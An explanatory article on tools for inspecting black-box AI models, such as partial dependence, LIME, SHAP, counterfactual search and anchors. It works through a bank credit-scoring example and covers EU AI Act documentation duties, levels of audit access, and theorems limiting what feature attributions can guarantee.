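# Tools for inspecting black-box AI models, and the documentation that makes them transparent

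## What a deployer can and cannot see in a black-box model

A black-box model is an AI model whose users cannot see how it turns inputs into outputs. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals to estimate patients' risk of disease, and employers to sort job applications. The people who rely on the output usually bought the model rather than built it, and they have only a login, a manual and the numbers the model produces.

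Organisations can find out more about a black-box model by running an inspection tool or by reading the developer's documentation. An inspection tool is a program that probes the model and produces an explanation of why a given input led to a given output; researchers call this field explainable AI, or XAI. The documentation describes how the developer built the system, how well it performs and where it fails. A tool can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't match what the model does, and documentation can appear complete but be no help to the people who work with the system.

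### A score of 0.31

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software firm. The model takes an applicant's details and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. One applicant is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. Her score is 0.31. Her details come from an illustration in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), but the score and the cut-off are made up.

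The loan officer has to act on the score today, and needs to know whether 0.31 means that 31 in 100 such applicants repay or only that this applicant ranks below someone with 0.40. The officer also needs to know whether one mistyped figure could have put her below the cutoff, and whether the model works badly for applicants like her. The bank's risk team answers for thousands of loans, so it needs error rates for the whole portfolio and for separate groups of customers, and some warning of when those rates will get worse. The software firm can find out much of this, but only if it knows which customers the bank will score. A regulator needs evidence that the system meets the law, in a form it can check without taking the firm's word. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, whether the refusal rests on a mistake, and what she could change.

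Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in professional work. Here the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer, though a bank that builds its own scoring model is both. The applicant is an affected person. According to the trade body Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the Act counts systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, and the strict requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.

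Article 86 of the Act gives an affected person a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer, but only where other EU law does not already grant that right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead for loans. Under either law, the applicant turns to the bank for an explanation, even though the bank did not build the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes a conflict of responsibility in which the companies that profit from a black-box model are not necessarily responsible for the quality of its individual predictions.

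### Secrecy and complexity

A model can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, or because nobody could understand it even with full access. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces this distinction to Rudin and, citing Burrell, adds the reader's lack of technical training as a third source of opacity. COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, though its documentation indicates that the model is not especially complex.

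Credit scores can easily be of the same sort. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, reported that lenders still widely used very simple models such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Imagine that the bank's model is one of these, with income and balance in thousands of dollars:

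$$z = -2.12 + 0.02 \times \text{income} + 0.08 \times \text{balance}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For the applicant, z = −2.12 + 1.00 + 0.32 = −0.80, which gives a score of 0.31. Anyone who has the three constants can repeat this calculation. They can also see that age doesn't affect the score, and that another $10,000 in the account would raise z to 0 and the score to exactly 0.50. The bank can see none of this while the provider keeps the constants secret, but the provider could quickly fix that by publishing them.

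If the model were instead a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, the officer would learn little even if the provider handed over every tree. A computer can retrace the calculation, but no person can follow it all at once, and it lacks the formula's convenient properties. If the bank advises the applicant to raise her balance to $14,000, Günther and colleagues point out, she will assume that $15,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Both assumptions are true for the formula above. In the random forest that they plotted, which used hours worked as one of its inputs, a person who followed the advice and then went further in the same direction was refused again. The applicant cannot tell from the advice alone which kind of model the bank has.

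The bank should therefore find out whether its model is secret or too complex to understand before it buys a remedy. If the model is secret, disclosure solves the problem. If it is too complex, the bank can choose a simpler model, as Rudin urges for high-stakes decisions, or use an inspection tool, whose reliability it would then need to check. Providers sometimes defend secrecy by arguing that applicants would game a known formula. Rudin replies that a good credit score should reward only changes that make someone a better borrower, so gaming it would do no harm. This reply is persuasive for savings and debts, but weaker for inputs that only correlate with repayment, because an applicant could change those without becoming more likely to repay.

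### Levels of access

The bank's ability to check the model for itself depends on the access the provider gives it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output), white-box access (everything inside the model) and "outside-the-box" access (the data, code and records that surround the model). A credit model's ordinary output may already be a score, so the first increase in access for the bank is seeing that score instead of only the decision.

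| What the provider opens | What the risk team can learn about the 0.31 | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The decision only: lend or refuse | Which changed inputs turn the refusal into an approval | How far the applicant is from the cut-off |
| The score or probability | How much each change moves the score | What happens at inputs nobody has tried |
| Weights and internal activity | The exact calculation | The data and choices that produced the weights |
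| Training data, code, internal test results | Whether the data included people like her | The calculation, unless the weights come too |

Access to the score, as well as the decision, lets the team see the effect of small changes in the input. With the formula above, adding $1,000 to the account raises the score from 0.31 to 0.33, and the team sees the change at once. If the team could see only the decision, it would have to add $1,000 ten times, getting nine refusals before an approval.

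However, Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. If a model takes 20 inputs with ten possible values each, 10²⁰ different applications are possible, and at a million queries a second the bank would need about three million years to try them all. Queries also cannot separate the effects of a system's parts. If the provider has added a fixed rule outside the model, such as automatically refusing anyone without a current account, the bank cannot distinguish the rule's effect from the model's.

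*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that any audit should have, because an auditor who sends an input and reads the output learns something about the actual system that no description can supply. This reasoning holds only if the auditor tests the same system that customers will use. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the outputs on those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

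Like the bank, most outside evaluators of AI models have black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about the model, and the time an evaluator gets. They wrote for people who test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, but the distinction is also useful to a bank, because it might get no weights and still receive a thorough account of the training data. The bank should also specify what it is buying, because definitions of white-box access vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes source code in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access.

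### Explanations that convince and explanations that are true

When the bank cannot see inside the model, it will probably rely on an explanation, which can be good in two unrelated ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

Suppose the provider adds a text generator that it trained on old refusal letters. For the score of 0.31, the generator produces the sentence "Your account balance is too low." This is plausible, because $4,000 is a low balance and officers have refused people for less. But suppose the model's score depends on the applicant's postcode and not on her balance. The sentence is then unfaithful to the model, and if she saves for two years and applies again with $14,000, she will still get 0.31.

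Günther and colleagues describe a subtler case, involving a model that predicts heart disease. They plotted SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs, for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The SHAP values for age were higher for older patients, so a doctor would conclude that the model assigns more risk to the same patient at an older age. But when they raised only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The plotted values were correct, but the shares of the other inputs can also change with age, and a plot for age alone leaves them out.

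Even if the bank's officers find the explanations helpful, the explanations may not reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, yet the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Asking people to judge directly whether an explanation is faithful to the model fails too, since they would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation.

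They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of simply judging it faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it must lose something, but they do not conclude that explanations are worthless. How to measure faithfulness remains unsolved. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how researchers rely on indirect tests based on different assumptions, with results that can vary across tasks and models.

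### Explaining one output, describing a whole system

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the 0.31 would leave out most of what the risk team needs. Górski distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single case (such as what moved this applicant's score), from global ones, which concern how the system works in general (such as how much income counts across all applicants). A local explanation may not hold even for the most similar applicant, and an error rate for the whole portfolio does not explain why this applicant was refused.

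People use the word "transparency" for several different things. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the AI Act, and finds no agreed definition. It treats explaining a particular output, disclosing the model's design and disclosing its weights as separate criteria. A provider can meet one and fail the others, so a bank that asks for "a transparent model" has not specified what it wants.

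### Two manuals for different readers

The AI Act divides the written description of a high-risk system between two documents, one of which, the technical documentation, is for inspectors. Article 11, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to write it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, so that national authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess products) can judge whether the system complies. The article does not list customers among the documentation's readers. Article 18, as reproduced in the *AI Act* guide from Charité, Berlin's university hospital, requires the provider to keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years.

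The bank gets the instructions for use. Their purpose follows from Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. In Recital 72, the legislators explain that this duty exists because some AI systems are opaque and complex, and that providers should write for the knowledge they can expect their deployers to have. The officer should therefore find in the instructions what a score of 0.31 means and for which kinds of applicant the score is unreliable. How the provider chose its training data and tested the model belongs mainly in the inspectors' file.

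The applicant receives neither document. The bank has to put together its explanation to her from the instructions for use and any tool the provider supplies, so if those are vague, the explanation will be vague too. The sales brochure also matters, because Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional materials. A claim in the brochure that the system can score self-employed people can therefore widen the purpose for which the provider is responsible.

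### What each kind of evidence can settle

Mathematics can partly answer whether the officer may rely on an explanation of the 0.31. A proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, but the bank has to establish that its own model meets them, and with black-box access it often cannot. Researchers can also test a tool by building a model whose workings they know, running the tool on it and counting the mistakes. The error rates apply to the models tested, so the bank has to infer how the tool performs on its own model. With large language models, researchers seldom know the true reason for an answer. They can change the input and check whether the model's stated reasons change to match, but this can expose a false reason more easily than it can confirm a true one.

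Trials with loan officers or doctors measure whether people decide better when given an explanation, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such trials cannot establish that the explanation is faithful to the model. Legal texts set out what a provider must write, and court rulings determine what a particular applicant could demand, but a document can meet a legal duty and still describe the model badly. A prototype manual shows that someone can write a usable one, but only an audit of published documentation can show how many providers have done so.

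## How the inspection tools compute an explanation

To explain a model that scores or classifies, an inspection tool sends it many altered inputs, records the outputs and condenses them into something a person can read, such as a curve, a list of numbers, a rule or a suggested change. Tools differ in how they alter the inputs and condense the outputs, and both steps depend on settings that someone has to choose. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, counted over 100 such algorithms in 30 surveys, but 91% appeared in fewer than ten of the surveys. Those that appeared more often include partial dependence, LIME, SHAP, counterfactual search, anchors, and simple trees or rules that imitate the model.

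Each tool's output is easiest to understand when the model is simple enough to need no explanation. Suppose a model grants a loan (an output of 1) if the applicant's income and savings are both high, and otherwise refuses it (an output of 0). Half of the bank's customers have a high income and half have high savings, independently of each other, so a quarter have both and get the loan.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

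A risk team that wants to know how savings affect the output across all customers can draw a partial dependence plot. The tool takes a set of real customer records, sets everyone's savings to the same value, leaves their other details alone and averages the model's outputs. It repeats this for the next value of savings and joins the averages into a curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, write the calculation as

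$$\hat{f}_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{f}(x_S, x_{Ci})$$

where x_S is the value that the tool imposes, x_Ci stands for customer i's other details, and N is the number of customers. Under the loan rule, the average is 0 when everyone has low savings and 0.5 when everyone has high savings, because only half of them have the income to match. The curve rises by 0.5, although no single customer's output can ever change by 0.5.

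Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves avoid this problem by drawing one line per customer instead of averaging. Half of the lines jump from 0 to 1 and the other half stay at 0. If the team colours the lines by income, it can see why.

Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 data points in which the outcome rose steeply with one feature when a second feature was positive and fell just as steeply when the second was negative. They trained a model on the data and plotted its partial dependence on the first feature. The curve was almost flat, as if the feature did not matter, while the ICE plot showed one group of rising lines and one of falling lines. They found a milder case in real data on Boston house prices, where the average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat. Predicted prices rose with age in some areas and fell in others,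 and the differences reached about 14% of the observed price range.

Both plots need only the model's outputs and a set of records, so a bank with black-box access can draw them from its own customer files. Someone has to choose the records and the values to try. With 10,000 customers and 20 values of savings, the tool sends the model 200,000 queries.

The results become unreliable when features are correlated. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* uses the example of a model that predicts walking speed from height and weight. To calculate the average prediction at a height of two metres, the tool sets everyone's height to two metres, including people who weigh less than 50 kg. The model returns a prediction for them even though its training data included no one like them. A bank's tool would similarly combine a director's income with a student's savings.

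*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) proposes accumulated local effects (ALE) plots as an alternative. The tool divides savings into narrow intervals. For each interval, it takes only the customers whose real savings fall inside it, measures how the output changes when their savings are set to one end and then the other, and adds up the changes across intervals. The savings tested stay close to each customer's real savings, and the bank needs two queries per customer, or 20,000 in all.

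Molnar cautions that a partial dependence curve shows only what a feature causes in the model, because the tool changes the feature and records the model's output. The curve is not evidence that saving more makes customers more likely to repay.

### Surrogate trees and rules

The bank can also train a readable model to imitate the black box. It runs its customer records through the black box, collects the outputs, and trains a small decision tree to predict those outputs rather than whether the customers repaid. It then measures how often the tree and the black box agree on records held back from training. For the loan rule, a tree that asks one question about savings and one about income reproduces the model exactly.

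The main setting is the tree's size. A tree with four questions fits on a slide but may miss much of what a complex model does, while a tree with 400 questions is as hard to follow as the model it replaces. RuleFit, which extracts if-then rules from many trees and combines them, is a compromise. Sovrano and colleagues rated it as more complete and more stable than a single tree, but harder to understand.

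High agreement is evidence that the tree matches the model only for customers like those in the records. Suppose that everyone in the bank's files with high savings also had a high income. A tree that used only savings would agree with the model on every record, but it would be wrong about an applicant with high savings and a low income. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) object to global surrogates because a simple model cannot capture all of a complex one, and users cannot tell where the two differ.

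### LIME

The same three researchers had earlier proposed imitating the model only in the neighbourhood of one input. They called the method LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. An officer would use it to find out which features pushed one applicant's score up or down. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the tool first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random, and asks the model for its output on each. It then fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimising

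$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where f(z) is the black box's output for a copy z, z′ is a list of the parts that remain in the copy, and D is the copy's distance from the original input x. The weight π makes close copies count for more. The user sees the coefficients of g for at most K features, and someone chooses K, the distance measure and the width σ of the neighbourhood.

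The width σ can determine the explanation. Suppose the loan rule refuses an applicant with a high income and low savings, the tool samples all four combinations of income and savings equally often, and D² is the number of features changed. The coefficient for income is then 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)), and the coefficient for savings is 1 minus that.

| Width σ | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
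| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With the wide neighbourhood, income and savings seem to matter about equally, but with the narrow one, only savings matter. The narrow result is correct for this applicant, because higher savings would get her the loan and a change in income alone would not. But when there are dozens of features, few copies fall inside a narrow neighbourhood, so two runs on the same applicant may give different coefficients.

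LIME can also report how well its linear model fits. For the loan rule, a linear model fitted over a very wide neighbourhood leaves a third of the variation in the outputs unexplained, so the officer should be wary of the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users this measure of fit. They also warn that the model being explained may be far from linear even close to the input, and that the parts used in the explanation may be unable to express what the model uses. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model classifies photographs as "retro" if it does so because of their sepia tint.

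The best example in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, shows the tool exposing a bad classifier. The classifier was trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation didn't have to be exact to be useful, since anyone could see that these words have nothing to do with religion. A bank that must give an applicant the true reason for a refusal needs a more accurate explanation.

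### SHAP

SHAP values divide the difference between one output and the average output among the features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took the method of division from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how cooperating players could share their joint earnings.

Imagine that the officer knows nothing about an applicant except that she is one of the bank's customers. The best guess for her output is the average over all customers, which is 0.25 under the loan rule. This is the baseline. The officer then learns her features one at a time, recalculates the average after each, and credits the change to the feature just revealed. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders:

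$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

F is the set of all features, and S is a set of features already revealed. v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random order. With two features, the fraction is always ½.

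For an applicant with a high income and high savings, the average output is 0.25 when nothing is known, 0.50 when only one feature is known, and 1 when both are.

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income revealed first | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 |
| Savings revealed first | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.375 | 0.375 |

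The baseline and the two values add up to the output: 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.

For the applicant with a high income and low savings, suppose the officer learns her income first. The average rises from 0.25 to 0.50, then falls to 0 when the officer learns about her savings, so income gets +0.25 and savings get −0.50. If the officer learns about her savings first, the average falls from 0.25 to 0, and learning her income doesn't change it, so savings get −0.25 and income gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of +0.125 for income and −0.375 for savings. Adding these to the starting average gives her output, 0.25 + 0.125 − 0.375 = 0.

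### Why correct numbers can mislead

The loan rule refuses everyone with low savings, so a pay cut would not change the decision for an applicant whose savings are low. If she reads "income: +0.125", though, she will probably conclude that her income is helping her and that a pay cut would hurt her chances. The table compares the SHAP values for all four kinds of applicant with what happens when one feature switches between high and low.

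| Income | Savings | Output | SHAP value, income | SHAP value, savings | Change if income switches | Change if savings switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −1 | −1 |
| High | Low | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 | 0 | +1 |
| Low | High | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 | +1 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |

Every SHAP value in the table is correct. The +0.125 for income comes entirely from the order in which the officer learns the income before the savings, when a high income does improve the applicant's prospects. Once the officer knows the savings are low, a high income adds nothing. The SHAP value averages the two cases, but only the second describes this applicant. In the last row, savings have a negative value, yet raising them alone would not get the applicant a loan.

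The values mislead because the two features interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other. Günther and colleagues list interactions among the limits on interpreting SHAP values. Without interactions, the values are easier to use. Lundberg and Lee show that if a model adds up weighted inputs and the features are independent, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average, or weight × (value − average). Suppose the average customer of the bank with the credit-scoring formula earns $60,000 and has $9,000 in the account. For the applicant with $50,000 and $4,000, income contributes 0.02 × (50 − 60) = −0.20 to the sum z, and the balance contributes 0.08 × (4 − 9) = −0.40. The negative value for her balance correctly suggests that more savings would help her. But an applicant with exactly $9,000 would get a SHAP value of 0 for her balance,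 although more savings would help her just as much.

Lundberg and Lee defend SHAP with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet their three requirements. The numbers must add up to the model's output, a feature missing from the input must get 0, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every situation, its number must not fall. None of these requirements concerns what would happen if the applicant changed something, so the theorem does not prevent the misreading above.

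### The choice of background data

The theorem also leaves open how to calculate v(S), the average output when only some features are known. The tool averages over a group of people called the background data. The calculations above used all of the bank's customers. If the bank uses only customers whose loans it approved, all of whom have a high income and high savings, the baseline becomes 1. The applicant with a high income and low savings then gets 0 for income and −1 for savings. Changing only the comparison group gives her a far better explanation than the earlier +0.125 and −0.375.

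Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two numbers, which is the loan rule with "high" written as 1 and "low" as 0. For an input of (1, 1), comparison with (0, 0) attributes half of the output to each feature, while comparison with (1, 0) attributes all of it to the second. They consider both answers valid because each belongs to a different comparison, and they want anyone who publishes such values to state which comparison they used.

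When features are correlated, the tool can average over the unknown ones in two ways. It can fill them in from the background data, even if the resulting person could not exist, which gives a marginal average. Or it can average only over people who share the known features, which gives a conditional average. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional average, then simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent. Practical implementations such as Kernel SHAP use the marginal average, according to lecture slides from LMU Munich.

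Suppose that a model uses only savings, and that high savings and high income always occur together. For an applicant with both, the marginal version gives income 0 and savings 0.5. The conditional version gives each 0.25, because knowing that an applicant has a high income reveals that her savings are high. A bank might run SHAP to check whether its model uses customers' ethnicity. Neither version can establish whether the model discriminates, because the conditional version can give ethnicity a share even if the model doesn't use it, and the marginal version can give it 0 even if the model uses postcode as a proxy.

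An exact calculation of Shapley values for 20 features needs the average output for 2²⁰ sets of features, or about a million. Kernel SHAP reduces the computation by sampling some of the sets and fitting a linear model, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that a particular weighting makes the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values when the tool uses every set. The weights are largest for sets that contain almost none or almost all of the features. With 20 features, a set with one known feature has a weight of 0.05, and a set with ten has a weight of about one millionth. Sampling adds random error, which shrinks as the number of queries grows.

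TreeSHAP is a much faster method for models made of decision trees. InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, a page of documentation for an open-source package, describes SHAP as efficient for tree models and comparatively slow for models in general. TreeSHAP computes exact values by following the branches of the trees, so it needs access to the trees themselves. The software firm that built a tree-based credit model can therefore compute exact values quickly, while a bank with only a login has to estimate them with many queries. The bank should ask the firm to supply the values with each score.

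### Counterfactual search

Refused applicants mostly want to know what they could change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed showing them a similar input for which the model would have decided differently. A computer searches for an input that produces the desired output and is as close as possible to the original.

One suggestion may be no use to a particular applicant. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore designed DiCE, which searches for several at once. To find k suggestions c₁ to c_k for an applicant x, it minimises

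$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}\big(f(c_i),y\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k)$$

The first term penalises suggestions that do not get the desired decision y, the second penalises distance from the applicant, and the third rewards suggestions that differ from one another. For two suggestions a distance d apart, the diversity score is 1 − 1/(1+d)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if d is 1. DiCE starts from random inputs and improves them in up to 5,000 small steps. It then undoes small changes one by one as long as the decision stays the same, so the applicant has less to change.

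The distance measure determines which suggestion counts as nearest. DiCE divides each change in a numerical feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical customer is from the median. With the credit formula, the applicant who scored 0.31 would reach 0.50 with $10,000 more in her account or $40,000 more in income. Suppose the deviation is $15,000 for incomes and $2,000 for balances. The savings then count as 5 units and the income as 2.7, so the tool suggests raising her income. If the deviation for balances is $8,000 instead, the savings count as 1.25 units and the tool suggests saving, although saving $10,000 would be equally hard for her in both cases.

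Non-numerical features are harder to handle. DiCE counts any change of category as 1, so a new degree counts as much as a new loan purpose, and Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that these distances do not reflect how hard a change is to make. Users can set their own weights, limit the range of a feature or freeze it. Without such limits, the suggestions can be absurd as advice. DiCE generated four ways for a young single woman on a low income to be classified as a high earner, and three of them included getting married. It also showed that a model that had refused a defendant bail would have granted it if he had been white. An auditor looking for racial bias could use that result, although the defendant could not act on it.

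In tests on four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's suggestions got the desired decision. On loan data, its sets of ten were up to eleven times as diverse as those of simpler methods, but the suggestions lay further from the applicant's original data. Anyone can check a suggestion by running it through the model. In this sense a counterfactual is always true of the model, but the check covers only that one point.

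The original version of DiCE needs gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. A neural network has useful gradients, but a random forest does not, because its output changes in jumps. Other search methods try many inputs and need only the model's decisions.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is enough to determine the model's decision. It would help an officer who wants to know when the explanation for one applicant also holds for others, which LIME's coefficients don't show. For the refused applicant with a high income and low savings, the anchor is "if savings are low, the model refuses". For an applicant who got the loan, the anchor has to include both income and savings.

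Ribeiro and colleagues judge a rule by its precision and its coverage. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the applicant, and coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. The tool starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For the applicant with low savings, the empty rule has a precision of 0.75, since the model refuses three-quarters of all customers. Adding "income is high" would lower the precision to 0.50, while adding "savings are low" would raise it to 1. The tool adds "savings are low" and stops, because the precision now exceeds the threshold of 0.95 set by Ribeiro and colleagues. The finished rule has a coverage of 0.50.

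With a real model, the tool has to estimate precision from samples. It uses most of its queries on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart, and accepts a rule once the estimated precision exceeds the threshold with enough confidence. For a 400-tree model that predicted bad loans, the tool produced the rule that a FICO score (a common US credit score) of 649 or less leads to a prediction of "bad loan". For scores between 649 and 699, the rule for a good loan also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

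The 0.95 holds for the samples the tool generates, so someone has to check that they resemble real applicants. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues drew the samples from real records. For images, they pasted parts of one picture over another, and found that the model still recognised a "beagle" under water or with a human body.

An anchor describes what keeps a decision in place, but not how to change it. An applicant with low income and low savings may correctly get the anchor "savings are low", but if she then saves more, the model will still refuse her because of her income. The Alan Turing Institute lists further limitations: the tool has to divide numbers such as income into bands, it needs many samples, and it may find no rule if the threshold is too strict. *MAnchors* (2025) aims to reduce the computation by storing rules from earlier inputs and adapting them to new ones.

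### Software

Most of these tools are free packages for the programming languages Python and R. In Python, the general machine-learning library scikit-learn draws partial dependence and ICE plots, and Molnar also lists PDPBox, effector and PiML. LIME and DiCE have their own packages, and Alibi's *Anchors* documents an implementation for tables, text and images. For R, mlr3's *Model Interpretation* covers the packages iml, DALEX and counterfactuals. DALEX offers general tools similar to iml's but puts more emphasis on comparing several models.

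SHAP's developers are still updating the package. Its *Release notes* (2026) list version 0.51.0 on 4 March 2026 and version 0.52.0 on 28 May. Norsk Regnesentral, a Norwegian research institute, develops shapr, which estimates the conditional version of Shapley values. The institute published the Python edition in August 2025 and has since logged further fixes.

Errors in a package can change the explanations it produces. In March 2025 the SHAP developers fixed an error that gave wrong values for tree models with missing data and had appeared with newer versions of scikit-learn. In version 0.52.0 they fixed the graphics-card version of TreeSHAP so that missing values follow the same branch as in the original model. They also added a message that appears when the package has used only a sample of the user's background data. A bank should therefore store the version number and settings with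 every explanation, or it may be unable to reproduce an explanation when an applicant complains.

The large cloud companies have offered the same methods as services. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify estimates SHAP values, Google's Vertex Explainable AI samples Shapley values, and Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard includes DiCE. These companies can change or withdraw a feature, so the bank should check the current documentation before building a procedure on it.

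### Choosing a tool

Sovrano and colleagues rated the tools from 1 to 5 for stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. They gave 4 to SHAP and partial dependence, 3 to ICE, and 1 to LIME, anchors and DiCE. The ratings are based on judgement, not measurement. The researchers had ChatGPT draft the scores, then revised every one after reading the literature. The low scores fit how the tools work, since LIME and anchors rely on random samples and DiCE starts from random inputs.

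| Tool | Question | Access | Chief assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, ICE | How does the output change with one feature, on average or for each customer? | Outputs, plus customer records | The feature can vary while the others stay the same |
| Surrogate tree or rules | What simple model behaves like this one? | Outputs, plus customer records | The imitation also holds for people unlike those in the records |
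| LIME | Which features push this output up or down nearby? | Outputs | The model is nearly linear within the chosen neighbourhood |
| SHAP | How do the features share the gap between this output and the average? | Outputs, plus background data; TreeSHAP also needs the trees | The background data are the right comparison, and in the marginal version features can vary independently |
| Counterfactual search | What change would reverse this decision? | Outputs; the original DiCE also needs gradients | The distance measure reflects what the person can really change |
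| Anchors | Which conditions are enough to keep this decision? | Outputs, plus data to sample from | The samples resemble the inputs that the model will meet |

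## Mathematical proofs about what explanations can guarantee

Every inspection tool relies on an assumption about the model, for instance that it is nearly linear for inputs close to the applicant's. A bank that can use the model but not see inside it usually can't confirm this assumption. Two teams of researchers have proved that when nobody can confirm it, an explanation can be perfectly correct for one applicant and still give no reliable information about what the model would do if her details changed.

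### SHAP values and random guesses

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines tools that give each input feature a number. A tool is complete if its numbers for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and the model's average output. It is linear if, when two models are added together, its numbers for the combined model are the sums of its numbers for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, are both complete and linear. The paper proves that for moderately rich classes of models, the numbers from any complete and linear tool can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves.

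A model with one input shows why. Suppose the account balance is the only input, and the officer wants to know whether a slightly higher balance would raise or lower an applicant's score. Completeness makes the SHAP value of her balance equal to her score minus the average score. Suppose also that two models both give her a score of 0.31, but near her balance of $4,000 the first model's curve rises and the second's falls. Far from $4,000, where most other customers are, both curves can be adjusted so that each model's average score is 0.50. The SHAP value is then −0.19 in both, so an officer who relies on it cannot tell the two models apart. If the officer answers "rises" 70% of the time on seeing −0.19, the answer is right 70% of the time for the first model and 30% for the second, the same as guessing at those odds without seeing the SHAP value.

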